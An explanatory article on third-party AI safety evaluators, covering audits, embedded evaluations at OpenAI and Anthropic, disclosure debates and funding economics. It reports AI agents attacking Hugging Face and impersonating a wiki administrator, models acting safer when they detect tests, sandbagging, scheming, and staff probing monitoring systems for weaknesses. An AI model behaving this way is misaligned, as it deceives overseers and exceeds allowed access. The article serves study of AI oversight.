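# Third-party AI safety evaluators: what they do for the public, what they cost the industry, and when to believe them

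## What is a third-party AI evaluator?

A third-party AI evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or examines its safety practices, and reports what it finds. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The companies that train these models, here called developers, include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). An evaluator might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people it works for, or whether the developer's safeguards would catch the deception.

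AI developers know much about their models that outsiders can't see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: attackers could use it, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show this information to outsiders and let them share their evidence and conclusions. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories have long done something similar. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI still gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer goods or food. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for evaluators and so have a stake in the field's growth, but its definitions are useful even to readers who disagree with its recommendations.

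### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures, describes or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that operates it. A typical evaluation might measure the share of trials in which the model lies about having finished a task.

Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's report of how much computing power it used for training.

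In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and statements to assure others that the statements are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An auditor might ask whether a company followed its own published safety policy when it released a model. Answering that requires internal test results, records of decisions and interviews with staff, not just the ability to use the model. This is why Brundage and colleagues include "deep, secure access to non-public information" in their definition of a frontier AI audit.

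An evaluation is narrower than an audit. A low score for lying shows how one version of a model behaved under the conditions of one test. It doesn't show whether the developer changed the model afterwards, or whether anyone monitors the copies that its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist in December 2025, though, a little inconsistently, they also counted a review by the nonprofit METR of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four grades of assurance. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes the science as too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

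### Who the evaluators answer to

METR, Transluce and SecureBio are nonprofits, with boards and donors but no shareholders. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures, among other things, how long a software task AI agents can complete. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it access and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. Transluce studies behaviours such as manipulation and builds open tools for analysing AI agents. SecureBio works on biological risk and produced the Virology Capabilities Test, a standard set of questions about laboratory work with viruses.

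Apollo Research, Goodfire and Accenture are companies. Apollo Research, which a directory of British visa sponsors lists as a limited company, concentrates on scheming. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines scheming as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Accenture is a large consulting firm that Anthropic names as one of its evaluators. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, is a borderline case. According to the OpenAI plan that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

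A nonprofit evaluator that needs a developer's permission to access a model depends on that developer much as a for-profit firm does, so nonprofit status alone doesn't make an evaluator independent.

Government institutes answer to ministers or department heads. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. State testers can draw on national security expertise that private groups lack, which matters when assessing how much a model would help a real attacker. They have mostly had no right to demand access to companies' models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

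Other evaluators are academic researchers who work without a developer's invitation. They answer to their universities and peers, use only what the developer has released to the public, and sign no confidentiality agreement with it. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 likewise had the same access as ordinary users, and only a select few saw models before release or anything private. An uninvited researcher can show that a public product misbehaves, but usually can't find out what the developer knew about it beforehand.

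### How an engagement runs

The outside testing of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, followed the usual order of events. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the arrangements and includes excerpts from the contracts.

**Contract.** The tester signs a non-disclosure agreement. In the excerpts, the tester may use its own work for research and academic publication only after OpenAI approves it in writing. The terms of the agreement and anything an unreleased model produces are confidential. OpenAI offers all its testers compensation, either money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the result.

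**Access.** GPT-5's testers received early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved before its release, and some of OpenAI's own results. Groups studying cyberattacks and biology tested the model with and without its safety measures, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the knowledge to answer it, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Several groups could read the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Reading it can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

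**Testing.** Evaluators have little time when a release date is near, so AISI writes and reviews its experiments, and drafts the form of the report, before it starts testing the new model. It then tests in three tiers. Automated tests come first. These are either question sets that another model grades or exercises in which an AI agent must find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. They take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two probing by hand. If the model's capabilities have jumped sharply, domain experts spend several weeks testing it, sometimes with a study of whether people perform a task better with the model than with an internet search. AISI described this scheme as an ideal it was still working toward, and it did not know how often a quick test would miss what a slow one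 would find.

The developer reviews the draft. OpenAI, for example, checks for confidential material and factual errors, and must approve the report. A company can often correct a real mistake, such as a tester's misunderstanding of how a tool works, but it can also use the review to influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want audits to allow the corrections while preventing the influence, which is difficult in practice.

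**Publication.** A summary of the evaluation usually goes into the system card, the document describing a new model's behaviour and risks that the developer issues with it. Some evaluators publish more themselves, as METR and the security firm Irregular did for GPT-5. But Brundage and colleagues found that some system cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, and that many leave out the evaluation methods.

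### OpenAI's three forms of external testing

OpenAI calls the GPT-5 tests independent evaluations, meaning that outside teams applied their own methods to an open question and drew their own conclusions. The subjects included scheming, offensive hacking, planning laboratory work, and how long the model could work unaided.

Methodology review starts from work that the developer has already done. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, OpenAI's staff trained it further themselves to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI shared its results and the details of its approach with reviewers over several weeks and asked them to identify problems. The reviewers' recommendations changed the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which ones it adopted and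 explained why it rejected the rest.

Subject-matter expert probing has specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in structured surveys. For GPT-5 and the earlier ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. The experts worked through biological scenarios they devised themselves and scored how much the model would have helped someone like them, compared with a novice.

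These arrangements differ in who reaches the conclusion. An independent evaluator reaches its own. A methodology reviewer comments on the developer's conclusion, which is closer to verification, and sees the experiment mostly through the developer's records. The experts on a panel provide judgements that OpenAI incorporates into its own assessment. A system card can describe any of these as "external testing", so a reader deciding how far to trust a result needs to know which form it was.

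### From GPT-4 to teams inside the company

OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The group that later became METR was one of the early testers. It was then a project of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. The British institute began building its team in November 2023. By the time it wrote up its early lessons, it had published results on four language models, run several pre-release tests, and started to set up joint testing with its American counterpart.

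Pre-deployment testing then became standard for at least a few developers, who gave a handful of outsiders a nearly finished model shortly before its public release. Evaluators also began to assess more than the model itself. By the end of 2025, METR had reviewed Anthropic's written argument about sabotage risk, which was as much about the company's reasoning as about Claude. But Brundage and colleagues still described most assessments at that point as one-off snapshots, with little attention to how companies were run.

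In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, several developers pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, which are outside teams that work within a developer for weeks or months. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, states that these teams should examine the AI systems, any serious incidents of harm, and the company's practices in training, deployment, oversight and safeguards. The signatories asked that embedding add to other independent researchers' access, not replace it.

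Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access close to what its own staff have. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. Their assignments go well beyond testing finished products. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site, starting in early December, examining how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will ask, among other things, whether training gives models a reason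 to subvert their developer's control and whether any have tried to do so during internal use.

People disagree about how deep the access goes. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) thought the arrangements at OpenAI were much narrower than the September promise.

### Apollo's case against testing only the finished model

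Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late or cover the wrong things. It gives three reasons, which other researchers had raised before.

Developers use their models internally, often long before release. During that time, a model could work against its developer, for example by running unauthorised copies of itself on the company's computers or by corrupting the training of its successor. An evaluator who first sees the model a week or two before launch would see it only after this had happened. Apollo counts the Hugging Face attack as an example, since the problem arose well before there was a final version to test.

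Much of the risk also depends on the developer's practices, such as whether its monitoring tools cover every place the model runs and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Two developers could run identical models and face quite different dangers, and testing only the model would not reveal the difference.

The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, the term Apollo Research (2026) uses for a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use and adapt its behaviour, for instance by acting more safely when tested. Apollo encountered this in October 2026 when it examined Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon. The model misbehaved much less often than its predecessors, but it also produced many more remarks that it might be under evaluation. In one case its chain of thought contained the words "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". Apollo reported the improvement but lowered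 its confidence in it in the same entry.

Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this argument, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the points about internal use and company procedures do not depend on Apollo's word, because they follow from what a final test covers. Evaluation awareness is a harder problem, and embedding only partly addresses it. A team inside the company can read records of real work, where the model has fewer signs that it is being tested, but the team will still run staged tests and have to question whether the answers reflect the model's usual behavior.

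Late testing can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues point to problems that the British and American institutes found before release and that developers then fixed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work but don't replace it. The industry has an interest in saying so, but Apollo Research concedes much the same about training, which it says developers understand far better than an outsider feasibly could. An outsider can build up skill in detecting scheming, which product development does not require, and apply it at several developers. Apollo adds that this works only if such reviews become normal practice rather than a one-off arrangement with a single willing company.

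## How do evaluators connect AI companies with governments and the public?

Apollo Research wants evaluators inside AI companies because only the companies have the information needed to assess the risks it worries about. Governments and the public know little about what happens inside these companies, though they would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. Economists call this an information asymmetry, which means that one party knows much more than the people who depend on it.

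The public may learn of an AI incident months after the company does. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. From 26 May, they made some of their edits from an account that imitated an administrator's, with a username that differed by a single Cyrillic letter. The public heard about this in early September. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier without disclosing it. Until the public heard, legislators and other developers could not take the incident into account.

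Companies could close the gap by publishing everything. *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, comes close to this. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes the idea as, roughly, letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment that any of them can run. Without such a deal, a company that published everything would reveal its training methods to competitors who shared nothing in return, and would show attackers the weaknesses in its monitoring.

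Third-party evaluators can see a company's confidential information and publish only their conclusions, which is a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. Anthropic says it aims for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Governments and the public would still understand less than the evaluators, and that gap narrows only if the evaluators can publish enough and people believe them.

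### From companies to the public

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what an evaluator can add. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

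Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but a reader could easily have assumed there was a comfortable margin when there was almost none. Nobody could have discovered this by testing Claude, because the relevant facts were about how fast the company's researchers were working.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what the facts meant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Outsiders can see that the company and a well-informed reviewer agree about the present danger but disagree about how close the next stage is.

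An outside review can lead a company to change what it publishes. After reviewing the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in similar ways.

A rater that relies on public information must decide how to score whatever a company keeps quiet, a problem it wouldn't have if it could see the company's practices for itself. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes the drawbacks of two approaches in a post on the forum LessWrong. If the rater makes its best guess, a company with unusually poor practices does better by saying nothing. If the rater gives bad marks for silence, the company can tell its staff and others that the rater has no idea what is going on. AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers on safety, initially gave Google a poor rating for security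 because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then said they found the ratings less credible.

### From companies to governments

Governments need much of the same information, as well as people who can explain it. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents. He told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had by then investigated the Hugging Face attack, so the senators could question someone from outside OpenAI whose organisation had examined the incident. Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also spoken in the Senate about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did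 not intend.

Much of the exchange between evaluators and governments is less visible. METR gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, works with the British institute and belongs to a consortium set up by the US standards agency, NIST. It also comments on draft rules. According to METR's list of its own updates, in 2024 it suggested that the US institute expand its guidance on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A regulator that skips this step may conclude that a model is weak when the test was badly run. In its November 2025 progress report, METR describes its research as feeding both "company risk management and government risk tracking".

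Governments could send their own officials into the companies instead of using third parties. The arguments for third parties concern skill, rivalry between government departments, familiarity with the companies, and intrusion.

One argument for private evaluators is that US officials mostly lack the skills to evaluate AI systems themselves. The National Security Agency can run some evaluations. CAISI has talented staff, but it sits in a department with difficult politics and may not have the administration's full trust. Private evaluators already do this work and can hire quickly.

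This fairly describes Washington in 2026, but not governments in general. The AI Security Institute built what it called one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, and a state body is better placed than a private one to get sensitive information about likely attackers. Private evaluators also have no staff to spare. Gyges (2026) considers METR too small for the role Anthropic has proposed for it (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*), although METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. For now the shortage of official expertise is the best of the four reasons, but it will weaken if the US government hires more people.

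Rivalry between departments is another reason to look outside government for expertise. The White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department all have some claim to AI policy. If one builds a team and another wins control of AI policy, the team's expertise may go to waste. An outside organisation can work for whichever department wins.

Even an evaluator that stays out of a contest between departments may not be politically neutral. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much effort into AI risk. Officials who distrust that movement may dismiss a finding because of who made it. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each developer to embed several organisations with different viewpoints,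 and to let them share where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees. This would partly address the problem, because a finding that evaluators with different politics agree on would be harder to dismiss.

Evaluators also know the people they are examining. They understand the jargon and can tell a joke from a serious remark in a company's internal chat. If a government agent joined that chat, employees might stop talking.

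Evaluators' closeness to AI companies has drawbacks. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit. Close contact also yields less publishable information than one might expect. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Those conversations can still help Apollo decide where to look.

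The last part of the argument is that permanent observers inside a private company are too intrusive if they work for the state. The Chinese Communist Party places officials in companies, and Americans have good reason not to copy that practice. Using a third party puts some distance between the government and the observers.

In the passage that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends embedded evaluators by comparing them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's employees. Those supervisors work for a regulator, so the comparison supports sending officials at least as much as it supports sending METR. It also suggests that Americans can accept officials inside companies when the law sets out what they may do. A third party keeps the government at a distance only to the extent that it can refuse the government's requests. If a minister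 or a White House aide could call an evaluator and get anything in the company's files, the company would face much the same intrusion as from an official, with fewer rules.

### Between rival companies

Developers could learn from one another's safety work, but they compete. Cotra writes that social and legal obstacles make it very hard for them to share detailed information privately, and that attempts to arrange this have run into difficulties (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Researchers at AI companies therefore read their competitors' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how others monitor models or train them to behave well. These documents usually leave out the details needed to copy the methods.

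The companies also have their own channel, the Frontier Model Forum, which has published a report on how its member firms arrange outside assessments of models' capabilities and safeguards. The report covers shared practices, which competitors can discuss more easily than the weaknesses of their own systems.

An evaluator can carry skills from one company to another without the companies exchanging anything. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new vulnerabilities. An evaluator's confidentiality agreement would stop it from telling OpenAI about a particular vulnerability at Anthropic, but a tester who has learned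 where such systems tend to fail can look in the same places elsewhere.

Shared software can do some of this too. The British institute built Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and released it for anyone to use. It handles tasks such as prompting a model, giving it tools and grading its answers. When a developer and an outside tester both use it, they can spend less time arguing about whether they ran the same test.

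Spreading methods between companies can conflict with ranking them. According to Shlegeris, METR deliberately made companies very hard to compare in its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models. A ranking puts pressure on the company at the bottom but also gives every company a reason to show the evaluator less next time. Shlegeris therefore thinks comparisons suit an evaluator that wants to push companies to improve, but may hinder one that relies on private information to describe the overall level of risk.

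### Should evaluators publish judgements or evidence?

People who support outside evaluation disagree about what an evaluator should publish. Some think its expert judgement is enough. The evaluator reads the company's secret material, decides whether the risk is acceptable and publishes only that verdict. They argue that most readers could not interpret thousands of pages of training records, and that the company has less to fear from publishing a verdict than from publishing the records.

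Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks the science is too immature for this. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on tests of good behaviour, it's hard to tell whether the developer has made it safer or taught it to pass the tests. The companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. AI evaluators also don't yet have agreed rules like those financial auditors use to check a company's accounts.

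Cotra would therefore have evaluators spend less effort checking claims and more investigating. They would form hypotheses about a risk and look for ways to test them, as scientists do. They would then publish as much of the underlying evidence as they could, which Cotra calls evidence transparency. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own views on the difficult questions of judgement.

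Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would see one another's safety practices in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the industry could help develop safety standards, and they would probably weigh safety against speed differently from company employees, since a catastrophe would harm them too but they have much less to gain from faster progress. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators. They can't easily tell a thorough investigation from a lenient one if they see only the verdict, so requiring evaluators to show their evidence and methods would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

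Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR explained its methods in its Hugging Face investigation but did not release its prompts or code. Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR faced a much tighter limit in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the kind of question that Cotra wants them to judge for themselves. METR did publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing.

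Anthropic's stated reason is serious, because publishing evidence that shows how a company sped up its research could help every competitor do the same, and many people who worry about AI risk want slower progress. The benefits Cotra describes are clearest for safety practices such as monitoring, where it is good for competitors to copy what works. An expert's judgement may be the most the public can safely have about research speed.

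Shlegeris offers two distinctions that help clarify this disagreement. The first is between generating facts and analysing evidence. A team generates facts when it tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, or whether an attacker can slip past a company's monitoring. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, assessing an argument that Anthropic had made from facts Anthropic already had. The two kinds of work probably need different skills, and Shlegeris sees no obvious reason for one organisation to do both. The people who try to break into a company's network don't need to work for the organisation that judges its overall risk. Shlegeris finds it odd that widely cited work on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing* by Brundage and colleagues, so often treats the two as one activity.

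Shlegeris also expects companies to supply most of the facts and third parties to generate only a small share. Cotra, too, wants companies to publish far more, but gives outside investigators a larger role in gathering facts. The difference matters because an analyst who works from the company's facts can miss whatever the company never looked for.

The other distinction concerns what Shlegeris calls "evidence-laundering", which means turning private evidence into a conclusion that others can share. Shlegeris doesn't mean the term as an accusation and plans to find a better one. A report does this when its conclusion depends on facts it leaves out. If an evaluator reports that a monitor missed 12 of 40 staged attacks, readers can't check the number, but they can decide what it means. If the evaluator reports only that the monitoring looks adequate, based on private facts, readers have nothing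 to reason from. The hidden facts can belong to the evaluator as well as the company. For example, someone who tests for dangerous capabilities may keep the questions secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

By this test, METR's October assessment of Anthropic involved a good deal of evidence-laundering, and METR disclosed this. Shlegeris treats the choice between laundering and transparency as a strategic one that depends on the case. Both positions allow an evaluator to publish every fact it can and identify the conclusions that rest on facts it has to withhold.

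### Information without authority

An evaluator can't stop a company from training or releasing a model, however much it publishes. Gyges points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A developer that invites an evaluator in can later ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. The AI Security Institute describes evaluations as a tool for decision-makers who must judge whether a system's safeguards are sufficient. If the company's managers decide to go ahead, only someone with separate power over the company, such as a government, can stop them.

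Information can also arrive too late to affect the decision. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models of 15 July, nearly four months earlier, might have crossed the early-warning threshold. Embedded teams may learn of problems sooner, but the public still has to wait for the evaluator to write its report and the company to review it.

Shlegeris argues that reports about present danger may also give very little warning, because the risks from AI may stay small until shortly before they become severe. Until then, an evaluator could accurately report low risk year after year. It could instead assess how well a company is preparing for later models, but that requires predictions about future AI, which governments and companies can dispute more easily than a test result.

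## In what sense is independent evaluation a public good?

Most people who benefit from an evaluator's reports never pay for them, which is the main reason for calling the work a public good. In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to keep out people who haven't paid. A lighthouse is the textbook case because every passing ship can use the light, and the keeper can't switch it off for ships that haven't contributed. Evaluators make several products, and only some of them are public goods in this sense.

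### Findings, software, people and private reports

Published findings fit the definition of a public good best. When METR posted its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026, any number of people could read it without using it up. Even if METR had charged for copies, the press would soon have spread its conclusions. Free findings can still be hard to use. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results covering 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

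Test methods and software also fit the definition of a public good well once their owner releases them. Hawk, METR's platform for running evaluations on a very large scale, is free for anyone to use, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists at least one government unit among the users. One more user costs METR almost nothing. Test questions fit less well, because developers can train on them and spoil them for everyone.

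Trained evaluators are a rival good, since someone who spends three weeks inside Anthropic can't spend the same three weeks inside OpenAI, and whoever pays their salary decides where they go. According to *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a forum post raising money for METR, the main limit on METR's work is hiring excellent researchers and engineers, for whom it competes with AI companies that offer rapidly rising pay. AI models can't yet do this work for them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training evaluators is partly a public good, though, because an organisation can't stop the people it trains from taking their skills to a regulator or a university. Each employer therefore has some reason to leave the training to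 others.

A private report to one client is a private service, like a building survey. The client can keep it confidential, and outsiders gain only if the client acts on it. One project can produce both private and public reports. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies and then a public one. According to METR's announcement, reposted by Backlist as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

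Whether an evaluator provides a public good therefore depends on what it releases. A team whose findings go mostly to a developer's own researchers provides a private service, even if the team is independent and does excellent work.

### A worked example

Suppose a test suite costs 10 to build. It would be worth 4 to each of five developers, who could use it to find faults in their models, and 15 to everyone else. Its total value would be 35, which is 25 more than it costs. But a developer that built it alone would pay 10 for something worth only 4 to it, so no developer would build it.

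The table shows what each group gains, after costs, under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Five developers together | Everyone else | Donor or seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the suite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developers split the cost | 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| A donor pays and gives the suite away | 20 | 15 | −10 | 25 |
| A seller charges each developer 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

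If the developers split the cost, each pays 2 for a benefit of 4. But a developer does better still by staying out if the other four go ahead, since they pay 2.5 each and the fifth gets the suite free. Economists call this free-riding. Up to two developers can stay out without the project failing, because three contributors would pay 3.33 each and still gain, while two would pay 5 each and lose. Every developer therefore has a reason to wait and hope that three others will pay. They could solve this with a binding agreement to contribute.

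A donor could fund the suite without anyone else having to agree. Even a donor who gave no weight to the developers' benefit would pay, since the suite costs 10 and is worth 15 to everyone else. But the developers would get a benefit of 20 without paying, and if they would eventually have split the cost themselves, the donation would only change who paid.

Selling access also gets the suite built. At a price of 3, the seller collects 15 and makes a profit of 5. But the seller must keep the suite and its results from people who haven't paid. Millions of other people, who would together have gained 15, get nothing because none of them has enough at stake to buy access.

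### Why developers supply too little

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the general problem for benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A benchmark with validity *B* is worth *V(B)* to society, and investing an amount *I* in it costs *C(I)*. Society does best when *V(B) − C(I)* is as large as possible, but a private producer maximises *αV(B) − C(I)*, where α is the fraction of the value it can capture. For a lone developer in the example above, α is 4/35, or about 0.11.

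Because α, the share of the value that the producer captures, is less than 1, the producer stops investing too early. If α were a quarter, it would stop when one more unit of cost would still bring society about four units of benefit. This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that producers can't capture all the value. The model explains why underinvestment happens but not how serious it is, because it takes α as given.

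Some harms fall mainly on outsiders, which makes α smaller. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, most victims would have no connection to the model's developer. Suppose a test suite for this risk were worth only 1 to each of the five developers and 30 to everyone else. The total value would still be 35, but the developers together would gain only 5 from something that cost 10. Even a binding agreement among all five wouldn't get it built, so someone would have to pay on behalf of the outsiders.

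A finding can also harm the company that pays for it, by embarrassing the company or attracting a regulator. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting was weak in areas where bad results could damage their reputation or lead to regulation, such as environmental impact. One interviewee at a for-profit company explained that power consumption depends partly on a data centre's location, and that some computing providers won't disclose even the zip code.

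Developers test their models a great deal. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. Independent repetition is much less common. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organisations had reported on the same metric, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Differences in how people ran the tests probably explain some of these gaps, but a reader with a single result can't know whether a second tester would have got something similar.

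### Who pays now

Donors pay for much of the independent work. METR lists foundations, individuals, pooled funds and the British AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract to assist the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier companies, though an earlier fundraising post said it was open to them within limits.

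In November 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main lines of work could use around $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. The following August, METR reported roughly $71 million in commitments, nearly five times as much, although commitments can cover more than one year. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group whose work includes building benchmarks, has also raised large sums. Its *Support Us* page lists a grant of about $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

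Money may no longer be the main shortage, at least for these two groups. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development. The complaints include building benchmarks too slowly and failing to keep up with requests from companies and governments. More money helps only if evaluators can find people to hire.

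The field depends on few funders. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided the funding it could trace, and that this funding was more concentrated than chance would produce. The funders sometimes included the developers being evaluated. If one large donor lost interest, several evaluators could run short of money at once. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes a pooled fund instead.

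Governments pay for their own institutes and sometimes for outside work. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares several ways to develop evaluations. A government institute that builds its own tests can use classified information and is independent of the companies, but the work is expensive and does little to help other evaluators develop. Contractors bring specialist knowledge but require more coordination. Grants encourage experiments and let several groups repeat each other's work, but officials have less control over quality. Companies can often build tests cheaply because they have the expertise and the models, but they have an obvious interest in the results.

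Donors also sometimes pay for work that a government needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month task force testing AI systems for manipulation. The task force worked for the EU AI Office, which needed the results before its new enforcement powers took effect in August.

AI companies contribute mostly in kind. METR makes "significant" use of free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, received $120,000 worth of access to OpenAI's products in March 2026, according to its *Financial Transparency* page. Such access is useful and probably costs the developer less than its list price, but the developer can withdraw it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as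 still relying on the goodwill of a small group of companies.

### Tests wear out

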